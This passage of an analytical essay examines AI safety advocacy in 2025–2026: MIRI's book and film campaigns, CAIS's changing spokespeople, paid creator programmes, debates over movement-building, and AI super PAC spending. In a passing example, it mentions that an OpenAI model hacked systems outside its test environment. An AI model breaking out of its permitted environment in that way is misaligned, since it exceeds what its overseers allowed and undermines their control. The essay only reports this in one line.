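The bestseller ranking is the firmest of these results, but it is weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems. MIRI reports the book's rank but not how many copies it sold. Rank depends on sales in a particular week, and MIRI told its supporters that the book might never have made the list without their help, so the ranking may partly reflect purchases by people who already agreed with MIRI. Getting supporters to act together still takes skill, and a place on the list can bring a book to the attention of reviewers and producers.

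MIRI tried to repeat this success in March 2026 with *The AI Doc*, a documentary for which two of its staff had given interviews. MIRI urged supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend so that more cinemas would show the film. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the film's makers reported sales of about 80,000 tickets in the first ten days, and said this was more than an average documentary earns in its whole run. MIRI still thought the film had not reached enough people.

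The best evidence of political influence is that Brad Sherman referred to the book in his full announcement, in February 2026, that he was pushing legislation on the control of AI. MIRI welcomed the bill but still thought an international agreement was necessary. The communications team's contribution is hard to judge, because Soares, chief executive Malo Bourgon and MIRI's governance researchers had handled most of MIRI's contact with policymakers.

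Public awareness was also rising for other reasons. Internet searches for "AI regulation" jumped in August 2025, a month before the book came out. Anyone who compared public opinion in early 2025 with that at the end of the year could easily credit the book with part of that rise.

MIRI reported that producing and promoting the book cost far more than the book earned, as the authors had expected. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. It raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million from a fund that matched donations, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 people gave, including 195 new donors.

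Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together they gave nearly four times what the fundraiser had raised. The new donors may indicate wider interest in MIRI's message, but the organization's financial security came mostly from these two people.

Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier called it less coherent than the authors' earlier work. She objected that they had drawn the same conclusions about modern AI, which learns from human writing, as they once had about hand-coded systems. A MIRI employee replied that Collier had got basic facts about the book wrong and that its online supplement answered her objection. A publicist could not have settled this dispute because it was about whether the argument was right.

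Some supporters had the opposite complaint. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the title could have started a huge public debate, but that other safety advocates had wasted the chance by adding qualifications and less frightening scenarios. Many of those advocates thought the danger was less certain than the title suggests, so they couldn't have repeated it without pretending to agree.

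MIRI has not published a test of how the book affected its readers' beliefs. When someone on the Forum asked how MIRI knew which of its projects had succeeded, an employee replied, in a personal capacity, that the book felt "like a slam dunk". The employee added that MIRI wanted donors who would pay for varied and unusual experiments, and accepted that people who wanted measurable results might give elsewhere. That may be a reasonable way to fund risky projects, but other groups cannot tell from it whether to copy the book campaign.

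### MIRI's experiments in 2026

By March 2026 MIRI's communications team had grown from five people to 13. MIRI's median forecast for its budget that year was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach. It planned to write less new material and to help people who already had audiences.

MIRI's hiring notice illustrated the work with an imaginary team meeting. One person reports on work with a well-known YouTuber and on a script to offer Netflix. Another has tested half a dozen metaphors for a point that often confuses people, and passes the best one to MIRI's leaders, Soares and Bourgon, to use in public. MIRI also wanted to hire an analyst to find out which communications worked. Duleba had seen the need for such evidence in spring 2024, but in December 2025 MIRI was still looking for someone to take charge of measurement.

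One of the new projects was AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that MIRI announced in June 2026. It covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hoped that people who were not worried about extinction would come for the other subjects and become more open to its views on long-term risk. It kept its goal but changed how it pursued it, much as message research recommends. However, readers may enjoy the news about jobs and ignore the rest, and MIRI has not reported whether this happens.

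In another experiment, MIRI asked people to sign up for a march on Washington that would go ahead only if 100,000 joined the list, according to *Open Thread 443*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The condition reassures people that they will not travel to an embarrassingly small march. The list also gives MIRI a clear measure of interest, although promising to march takes less effort than travelling to Washington.

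Public attention to AI risk then rose sharply because of an event outside the campaign. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, posted online that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reports that the post passed 170 million views and that the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown within days. Coxon thought people responded because they had seen AI-driven cyberattacks over the previous months.

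MIRI responded with a post declaring that the global conversation on AI had begun. MIRI's earlier work may have helped people understand what Coxon was talking about, but nobody has measured this. Coxon had worked inside two AI companies and had given up a job over the issue, which gave his post qualities that a communications team cannot easily create.

### A broadcaster at the Center for AI Safety

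The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy. In May 2025 it hired John Sherman, an award-winning journalist who had also made commercial films, as director of public engagement. Sherman had started a podcast, *For Humanity*, in late 2023 after reading about existential risk and becoming alarmed. According to CAIS's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, the show had gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months.

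Sherman's role at CAIS was to build a team, start a podcast network, run advertising, influencer collaborations and local campaigns, and serve as national spokesperson. This gave him influence over strategy, because he could help choose audiences and how to reach them, and over the message, because he would speak for CAIS in his own words. In the announcement he described extinction as "quite literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

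Sherman left a little over two weeks later because of remarks he had made on his podcast before CAIS hired him. He had said that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood how great the danger was. People discussing the case on the Effective Altruism Forum understood that CAIS had fired him, but disagreed about what he meant. His defenders took the remarks as a prediction of how people would behave, while a critic summarised them as a call to burn the laboratories down.

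Several participants thought CAIS was wrong to let him go. One argued that it had given in to a pressure campaign and made the campaigners' complaints look valid. Another asked why CAIS had hired him if it was going to dismiss him over a compilation of clips from his show. A third suspected that the decision was a mistake but guessed that CAIS was protecting its reputation, since few organisations that spoke openly about existential risk were also respectable enough to attract large donors and promote legislation.

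Others thought an advocacy organisation had good reason to be careful. Remarks like Sherman's could make it harder for colleagues to build alliances and get laws passed, so one participant suggested people should say such things, but perhaps from a different organisation. The critic made the more serious argument that a public speaker addresses everyone listening, including unstable people who might take a prediction of violence as encouragement.

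Another participant replied that Sherman had not called for violence, and that American law treats speech as incitement only when it calls for violence in the near future. The critic answered that the speech could be legal and still dangerous. Danger is a better standard than legality for choosing a spokesperson, because an organisation can decline to employ someone whose remarks are legal.

Violence against the industry became a public issue. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and an OpenAI executive blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". Posting about a bestseller does not show that the book caused the attack, but safety groups can expect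 opponents to link the two, so their spokespeople need to reject violence clearly before anyone asks.

CAIS could have avoided much of the trouble by more thoroughly checking Sherman's podcast, which was public and one of the main reasons to hire him. CAIS had also published his description of families being slaughtered, so it evidently accepted frightening language about extinction. It needed to agree with him in advance on the limits of that language.

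Two weeks was too short to build a team or change opinion, so the episode is almost no evidence of whether Sherman's campaign would have worked. It is also a poor example of a publicist distorting researchers' views for effect, since he had become a campaigner because he was frightened himself.

### A corporate strategist takes over

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later advertised for a *Head of Public Engagement*, an even broader role. The head would "define and execute the org-wide public engagement strategy", manage budgets, lead the response to breaking news and report to the executive director. They would also manage risks to CAIS's reputation and need good instincts in a crisis. The advertisement did not mention Sherman, but his departure had shown why those duties mattered.

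In the advertised role, the specialist would decide how to pursue a goal that CAIS had already chosen. CAIS called public awareness the biggest bottleneck in AI safety and wanted to "maximize the amount of attention that AI safety receives". A specialist with real influence over strategy should be able to question that goal, since attention may not lead to political decisions.

On 8 June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced that it had appointed Rochelle Nadhiri, who had two decades of experience in communications and public affairs. She had been head of communications at the trading company Robinhood and had managed a $50 million research fund at Meta. CAIS said she would oversee media relations, "narrative strategy" and public-facing communications (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Her role clearly included work at the message level, and the job advertisement suggests that it also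 included strategy.

Nadhiri's first public statement was much calmer than Sherman's. She described AI safety as a concrete problem that affects institutions, policy decisions and people's lives, and she promised clarity and urgency. CAIS had replaced a campaigner who had a large personal following with a corporate strategist experienced in managing an organisation's reputation. The change may have made another embarrassment less likely, but it doesn't show which of them would have persuaded more people.

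CAIS became much more active in popular culture after Nadhiri arrived. On 3 October 2026, Team Human, a campaign supported by CAIS, began calling for an international slowdown in AI development. CAIS's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that more than 60 well-known creators led the campaign, including the engineer Mark Rober and the animation channel Kurzgesagt. Many published videos explaining why they had joined.

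Five days later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said in a press release that the creators had more than 300 million subscribers combined. That figure counts a person once for every participating channel they follow, and many subscribers will not have watched the videos. The campaign did include a political request. The creators invited viewers to sign a statement, and CAIS promised to deliver the signatures to legislators.

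CAIS also ran a songwriting contest, with $25,000 in prizes, with HiiiWAV, a creative technology incubator in Oakland. The winning song was about what people and the environment lose when machines make art. The third-place song was about building something nobody can control. The judges included CAIS's own safety experts, so the organisation was evidently willing to reward work about harms other than extinction. From 6 to 8 October, CAIS helped host a private retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators, philanthropists and media executives.

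The evidence doesn't justify crediting Nadhiri with all this. The press release quotes CAIS's president, Devin Kim, and does not mention her. Team Human also began less than four weeks after Coxon's resignation, when creators had an unusually good reason to talk about AI. So far the public record shows more activity by CAIS and well-known people willing to take part, but no measured change in opinion or policy.

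### Frame pays for a subject

Through programmes for online creators, organisations hand part of the work to outsiders. The Frame Fellowship ran its first course in San Francisco from January to March 2026, with 11 fellows chosen from more than 150 applicants. It gave them money, a studio, office space and advice from established creators. The fellows included a former climate activist and a creator who had made videos about novels.

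Frame required 60% of the fellows' output during the eight weeks to be about AI's effects on society, including workplace automation as well as catastrophe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The organisers therefore set the broad subject, and the fellows decided how to present it. The fellows worked mainly on messaging, though some also organised protests and policy tools.

The founders reported more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views in eight weeks. Each fellow made about three pieces a week, and each piece averaged about 27,000 views. A few videos may have drawn most of the views, while many drew hardly any. For comparison, Drew Spartz, an experienced creator who advised the fellows, has said that one of his videos reached 10 million views.

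Frame's founders also reported that many fellows' audiences grew two- to twelvefold. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting numbers, since a creator with 500 followers needs only 5,500 more to grow twelvefold. About 60% of the fellows then received money or contracts from organisations such as ControlAI and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. This shows that other AI safety groups valued the fellows' work, but Frame wanted to reach the public.

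Frame may have reached new people. Janet Oganah, a fellow who was born in Kenya and had lived mostly in London, talks about AI mainly in relation to work. About 70% of her TikTok audience are women, and she has followers in the African diaspora, Britain, the United States and East Africa. A safety institute would struggle to build that following itself. Frame's founders have not reported whether viewers remembered the videos, changed their minds or did anything afterwards.

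The founders told other organisers to focus on inputs instead of outcomes, by making more videos and testing ideas faster. That advice suits a creator who is learning the trade, but a funder still has to judge outcomes, because 260 videos could have no effect on policy.

Other groups pay creators through sponsorship and grants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 projects through its digital media accelerator by spring 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Creators do not always agree with the groups that pay them. Hank Green, whose *SciShow* had accepted sponsorship from ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe that AI would kill everyone. His independence may make his audience trust him more, but a sponsor has to accept that he might disagree publicly.

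### Plz Don't Kill Us pays for freedom

Plz Don't Kill Us, the July 2026 Berkeley bootcamp that MIRI helped fund, gave creators much more freedom. The nearly 60 participants stayed at Lighthaven, a venue popular with the LessWrong community. One of the organisers, who goes by keltan, worked at MIRI. The others included Aella, a writer and sex worker with a large online following, and Ronny Fernandez of Lighthaven.

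Before the programme began, Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow* reported that participants would receive free lodging and $2,000 each. In return, they had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed a day had to leave. Transformer reports that the videos could be about anything, as long as they were not carelessly misinformed or needlessly cruel. Organisers repeatedly told the creators they did not have to mention AI.

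The organisers wanted to avoid sounding like standard AI safety content, and they also worried about pressuring participants. Fernandez feared that the programme would turn into an "indoctrination camp" unless the organisers worked hard to prevent it. They also hoped that some participants would become famous and later help the movement. The creators worked on messaging when they posted about AI, and had no formal part in choosing MIRI's goals.

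If everyone had stayed and posted daily, the group would have made about 1,800 videos. Most participants never had a video go viral, and the most popular video on the programme's feed was a joke about a friend who had texted her ex-boyfriend. In the standout video about AI, science communicator Avisha NessAiver corrected false claims about how much water data centres use. It received more than 6 million views and 800,000 likes.

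That was a success in science communication, but its political effect is unclear. Anger about data centres has brought many people into the campaign against AI companies, and a video that corrects one of their complaints could make some of them less angry. A safety group that wants to be trusted should welcome the correction anyway, but it should not count the 6 million views as support for its policies.

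Another participant, Avalon Warren, usually posted about fashion and make-up to more than 1.3 million followers, but during the programme she made a video about the Hugging Face incident. The organisers saw this as the kind of result they wanted, because she had chosen to explain AI to people who followed her for other reasons. Nobody has reported how those followers responded.

The organisers had not completed a full review when Transformer published its account. keltan thought the main achievement was finding talented people and getting them working on AI risk. He had also hoped the programme would get more views per dollar than advertising, but outsiders would need its total cost and total views to check. The $2,000 payments alone would have come to nearly $120,000, not including a month's accommodation.

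### Does paying creators amount to astroturfing?

Critics accused both programmes of manufacturing a popular movement. The charge has some merit, because established AI safety organisations helped to pay for content from people who appear online as independent. Marc Andreessen was poorly placed to complain about "dark money", since his own firm had just finished an eight-week programme for content creators, but this does not refute the charge.

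Wyn, one of the participants, argued that artists have always needed resources and that money cannot make an audience connect with them. This is a good defence of paying creators, but it does not address disclosure. Viewers may like a video and still want to know who paid for its maker's food and lodging.

The organisers could also point out that they had recruited in public. In April 2026 *Open Thread 431*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, had invited applications and named Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes among the mentors. They also let reporters in. This made the programme easy to learn about, but someone who saw a single 15-second video might have no reason to look into it.

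The organisers' best answer was that creators were free to choose their content. Fernandez said that if participants believed existential risk shouldn't be taken seriously, he would encourage them to argue that. Yet Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that made this argument. The creators may have been persuaded by what they learned, or people who already agreed may have been more likely to apply. The creators may also have wanted to please their hosts, a pressure Fernandez acknowledged.

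keltan's hopes for the future make full independence harder to claim. He said that connections with successful creators would be valuable because "if we ever need to call on them, then we can". A creator is free to refuse such a call, but the audience should know about the relationship if the answer is yes. A short notice in each video that came out of the programme would have met much of the criticism without giving the organisers any control over what the creators said.

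The video essayist CJ the X, a mentor who had advised MIRI on communications, wanted it to give up more than control over videos. CJ thought the AI safety movement seemed too close to Silicon Valley to win the trust of people who resented the technology industry. CJ told MIRI that it needed to be "losing control of the narrative", but doubted that its staff could let go of being right. This advice was about strategy, since it concerned who should lead the public argument and what it should be about, and MIRI's leaders decided whether to take it.

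## Should they help choose the goals, or only the words?

CJ the X wanted MIRI to give up some control over what the public argument is about. Few people in the AI safety movement would go that far. Some want researchers to decide both the goal and the message, while others want communications specialists involved before anyone sets the goal. Organisers such as Alex McCoy want the public's concerns to reshape the agenda, and Anton Leicht thinks nobody should be building a popular movement.

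### Researchers set the goal and the message

MIRI, which wanted a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI, defended this view in its 2024 communications strategy. Several people had told Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, that MIRI should be more diplomatic. They advised it to stay within the range of opinions that politicians consider respectable, and to avoid losing credibility by sounding strange. MIRI gave three reasons for rejecting this advice.

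One of MIRI's reasons for being blunt was that many other organisations were already being diplomatic. MIRI believed that many of their staff agreed with it in private but gave a watered-down version in public, so hardly anyone was making the full case. This is a good reason for one organisation to be blunt, but not for all of them. If every group adopted MIRI's tone, MIRI would no longer be filling a gap, and legislators who wanted help with a modest bill would have no group to ask.

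MIRI also thought that audiences had grown numb to ordinary politics and could tell when somebody was manipulating them. This is plausible, but MIRI offered no evidence for it. It is also a better argument against insincerity than against moderation, because someone who believes that compulsory audits would make AI safer isn't manipulating anyone by asking for them.

MIRI's main reason was that softened demands cannot win strong policy. Legislators form coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI feared that they would weaken an AI law until it no longer protected anyone. It expected legislators to pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that the technology would kill everyone, including their own children. This argument depends on a technical belief about which policies would work. A message that wins only a testing law has failed if nothing short of a worldwide halt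 would work, but someone who thinks strict testing would remove much of the danger would call it a success.

ControlAI's campaign rests on a similar view. Alfour (2026), who devised the group's plan for approaching institutions directly, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policymakers have never heard about superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He thinks policy organisations worry too much about respectability because they wrongly believe persuasion is the obstacle. If he is right, a researcher who meets policymakers and explains the risk plainly can achieve most of what is needed, and a public relations specialist has little to add to the strategy.

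But honesty leaves many choices open. A researcher can truthfully tell a senator that AI may kill everyone, that an OpenAI model hacked systems outside its test environment, or that the law doesn't require an independent audit. The researcher has to know something about the senator to decide which to say first and what to ask for.

MIRI made choices of this kind too. Its strategy put policymakers and their staff first, then the advisers they consult, especially those with experience in national security. It also included the general public, because elected officials want to please their constituents. Alongside its main request, MIRI made a smaller one, asking governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch" so that they could halt AI development later if they decided to. Duleba explained this strategy in her own name, so MIRI had not limited her to choosing words. MIRI had decided not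 to negotiate on its goal or its standard of candour, and it accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings.

### Specialists join before the goal is fixed

The argument for involving specialists from the start is that a group that doesn't know whom it must persuade may choose a goal it can't reach. It may find this out only after raising money, recruiting supporters and promising them a particular law.

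In the US Congress elected in November 2026, for example, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so an AI law needs at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supports it.

The president can also veto the bill. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Supporters would then need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

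A group that built its campaign around anger at billionaires might discover very late that it needed these Republicans. A campaign strategist would have asked at the beginning who they were and what they could support. The conservatives in the Engagious focus groups, for example, preferred specific measures to "more regulation". That preference affects what a bill should contain as well as how to describe it.

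The best-known research on whether communicators belong in top decision-making is the Excellence Study, led by the American public relations scholar James Grunig. Larissa Grunig, James Grunig and David Dozier reported its full results in *Excellent Public Relations and Effective Organizations* (2002). In the early 1990s the team surveyed just over 300 companies, government agencies, non-profits and associations in the United States, Canada and Britain. It sent separate questionnaires to the head of communications, the chief executive or another senior manager, and a sample of employees, and about 5,000 people replied. It then interviewed people at 25 of the organisations.

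The team combined many of the answers into a single index of excellence. Organisations near the top of the index tended to have heads of communications who worked as managers instead of technicians and knew how to research their publics. These communicators also tended to belong to, or at least have access to, the "dominant coalition", the small group with the power to set an organisation's course. Their chief executives valued communications more highly.

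These results are correlations, so they cannot show that giving a communicator a part in strategy makes an organisation more effective. A successful organisation can afford an experienced head of communications, and a chief executive who already values the work is more likely to invite that person to important meetings. The study also relied on what people reported about themselves and their own organisations. Chief executives estimated the return on communications spending, and nobody checked their estimates against the accounts.

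The reasoning is also partly circular. The index of excellence included communicators' contribution to strategic planning and their support from senior managers, so it is unsurprising that departments rated excellent had more influence over strategy. The study describes in detail organisations that take communications seriously, but it doesn't show whether an AI safety group's next campaign would go better with a publicist on the committee that chooses the goal.

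People who want researchers to keep control of the goal can also object that specialists will steer a group towards whatever it can win. A simple calculation shows why this matters:

value of an ask = chance that it becomes law × reduction in risk if it does

Suppose a compulsory audit law has a 40% chance of passing and would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Its expected value is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 points. An international treaty has a 2% chance of being adopted but would reduce the risk by 50 points, so its expected value is 0.02 × 50, or 1 point. The treaty is better even though it will almost certainly fail. If its chance is 1% instead, its expected value drops to 0.5 points and the audit law is better.

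All of these numbers are invented, and real campaigns affect one another, since an audit law might make a treaty easier to achieve or use up the political will for one. But the calculation needs both kinds of expertise, because a specialist in legislative campaigns can probably estimate the chance of passing better than a researcher can, and a researcher can better estimate what the law would do. A specialist who considers only the chance of passing will nearly always recommend the audit law, and a researcher who considers only the effect will always recommend the treaty.

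This is a reason to consult specialists before choosing a goal, but it doesn't require letting them choose it. It also assumes that the specialists know what is politically possible, and political professionals have a mixed record of judging that.

### Public concerns reshape the agenda

McCoy and John Sherman, whom the Center for AI Safety dismissed as its spokesman in 2025, want to involve far more people than a few professionals. They argue that the movement should take up the concerns people already have about AI, including those about their jobs, their children and the data centre planned for their neighbourhood.

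McCoy's reasoning comes from community organising, where a common rule is to put the people most affected at the centre. He told Transformer that the reason for this is that those people will fight the hardest, not that it displays virtue. He also thinks that arguments about safety can never match the industry's money and influence unless the movement allies itself with groups that have power of their own. He sees job losses and surveillance as symptoms of a deeper problem, a set of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account, and he thinks people worried about extinction are trying to solve the same problem.

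Sherman cares most about extinction risk but thinks the movement has to take "side roads" to reach people on it. He imagines a family in Ohio where the father is uneasy about the AI policies at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and a daughter at college wants to leave and work in construction. Sherman would approach each of them about their own worries. He would also rely on ordinary people to speak in their own communities, because he thinks AI safety advocates sound like strangers speaking another language.

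Besides the Seismic ranking, a British study gives this view some support. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised study in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100.

The essay also compares two campaigns. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march, and a town can refuse permission for a building, while no single authority can halt AI worldwide. The comparison shows that people readily act against a nearby threat they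 can stop, but it is weaker evidence about which national message would recruit them.

No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the November 2026 election cycle, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news report that draws on a Politico investigation. The report attributes the safety side's success to its decision to translate an abstract fear of extinction into concerns about jobs, children's safety and data centres.

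The obvious danger is goal displacement, in which an organisation adopts an easier goal as a means to its original one and then pursues the easier goal for its own sake. A safety group might campaign about jobs or children and win a law that does not address catastrophic risk.

Data centres are the clearest example so far. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). These votes could slow the industry a little if suitable sites become scarce. But a company can build in another county or country, and a land-use vote doesn't require anyone to test a model or report an accident.

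A bill in Congress shows how displacement could happen in legislation. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026, covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one clause would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill would leave state protections for minors in place.

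Under that version, campaigners who had won a state law on chatbots and children would have kept it, but those who wanted their state to require stricter audits than the federal government did would have lost the chance. Both groups might have belonged to the same coalition, but only the second would have had a reason to fight the clause.

On 19 November, 16 days after the election, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version. The federal rules would now set a minimum, and states could keep or pass stronger ones. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change helps people who worry about catastrophe, and it followed an election in which many candidates had talked about data centres. Nobody has shown that the election caused the change, but campaigning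 on popular concerns evidently did not push the other issues off the agenda.

Some of the winning candidates also had a record on AI safety, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the country's most sweeping state AI laws. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, re-elected as a senator for Georgia, accused technology executives of building bunkers while they warn that their products could cause human extinction. Sherman could reasonably cite that speech as an example of an indirect approach that reached its goal.

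Speeches are easy to make, however, and Congress has little time. Lau and colleagues list the subjects that incoming committee leaders and other lawmakers have promised to investigate, including Nvidia's chip sales, data centres, surveillance, online platforms and the White House's ties to the industry. Some future committee chairs were also lobbying against a special panel on AI because it might take over part of their jurisdiction. A safety group that helped elect these lawmakers now needs someone who knows which clauses matter and will notice if they are removed.

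Sherman's approach also creates pressure to compromise on accuracy. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues that safety advocates lose more than they gain by correcting people's claims about data centres, because the corrections sound condescending. That may be true of the tone many of them use. But if a movement lets false claims stand because they are popular, its opponents can easily use them to discredit everything else it says.

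### The case against building a movement

Leicht doubts that advocates could keep a popular movement aimed at the right goal, however carefully they planned it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that trying would probably do more harm than good, even by the standards of people who worry about catastrophe.

He first argues that researchers don't yet know which AI laws will be useful, because the technology keeps changing. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, its central demand would already be unworkable. A small group of experts can quickly drop an outdated demand, but thousands of volunteers who have marched for it may see the change as a betrayal.

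Other movements can point to results that justify a new demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction from AI, so the leaders of an AI safety movement would have no agreed way to show that a new policy served the movement's original purpose.

This increases the risk of capture, in which people with other aims gradually take over the movement. Leicht expects many recruits to join because of hostility to corporations, worry about the environment or other popular causes. These causes have simpler demands and more visible victories, so they would come to determine what the movement does. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* raises a related doubt, noting that striking Hollywood writers, residents protesting against a data centre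 and researchers studying superintelligence have little in common. One person it quotes suggests that such groups might find a common aim if they met regularly, but many others are sceptical.

Leicht also thinks that paying for a movement can destroy the value of public support that already exists. Politicians who receive 5,000 angry messages care less about those 5,000 votes than about the wider public mood the messages may reflect. If they find out that donors paid to produce the messages, they can infer much less about that mood.

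A numerical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that voters in the state care strongly about an AI bill. If they do, the chance of a flood of calls is 80%, and if they don't, it is 10%. If the calls come, the senator should raise the estimated probability that voters care to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. Now suppose a funded campaign is generating calls, which raises the chances of a flood to 90% if voters care and 60% if they don't. The same flood of calls should then raise the senator's estimate only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

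Leicht's real example is the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. He thinks opposition to the ban influenced politicians because they believed it was genuine. PauseAI also campaigned against the ban, but its part was tiny compared with that of the populist right, led by the broadcaster Steve Bannon. If safety donors had spent the previous year organising on the populist right, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the whole revolt as the donors' work.

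Finally, he fears that experts could lose credibility. Research on environmental protest suggests that radical groups can help moderate groups, but only when the public sees the two as clearly separate. AI safety organisations often share donors, staff and history, so opponents could easily blame a policy institute for something a protester did. His fear does not seem exaggerated after the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home. The suspect had earlier posted in PauseAI's online forum, and the attack led people to argue about the rhetoric of the whole field.

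Much of this argument is persuasive, but public anger grew far beyond anything safety donors could have produced. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Senators could now judge the public mood from polls and ballot measures instead of telephone calls, which are much easier to fake. A popular movement against parts of the AI industry now exists whether or not safety groups want one. They still have to decide whether to work with it, and if they stayed away, others would write its demands.

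His prediction about astroturfing has also not come true so far. Safety groups paid for video creators, films and advertisements in 2026, and critics attacked them for it, but politicians did not start treating public concern as fake. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be much more afraid of going against voters on AI than of the industry's money.

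Leicht wants the field to stay in politics, but prefers narrow organisations that speak for a particular group or issue, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by supporting laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Because such groups have limited aims, people with other causes cannot easily take them over.

But he also sees an advantage in the public not identifying these groups as primarily concerned with AI safety, because that would protect the rest of the field from their mistakes. If the same safety donors paid for them, this would look more like astroturfing than a march under PauseAI's own name does. His proposal works only if the groups represent the people they claim to speak for and disclose who funds them.

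### What the opponents' professionals achieved

Advocates of professional campaigning often point out that the other side already has professionals, most visibly at Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that the network's leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide who had been a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

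They copied Fairshake's method. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that a group using this method raises an enormous fund, uses it to punish candidates who support regulation, and gives money to friendly or possibly friendly candidates in both parties. A rival network, Public First, soon formed to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Much of its backing comes from the AI company Anthropic, so it doesn't simply represent the AI safety movement.

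The table combines figures from Stan and NDTV Profit. Some races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published its report.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Primary in New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |

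Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's 59%, but the gap is weak evidence that the industry's professionals were more effective, because they spent widely on safe seats, where their money made little difference. A committee that backs 40 certain winners and eight candidates in close races will have a success rate of 83% even if it loses every close race.

Fairshake shows the same pattern. Its spokesman claimed victory in about 92% of its races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

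Leading the Future mostly avoided close contests in the autumn. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The biggest late gamble by Leading the Future's allies was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that Graham lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points.

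The network's clearest success was the defeat of Bores, who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI. Even this victory did little for the network's policies, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. In a news report republished by Encode, the policy writer Dean Ball suggested that Lasher might be worse for the industry, because he supports a moratorium on data centres and Bores does not.

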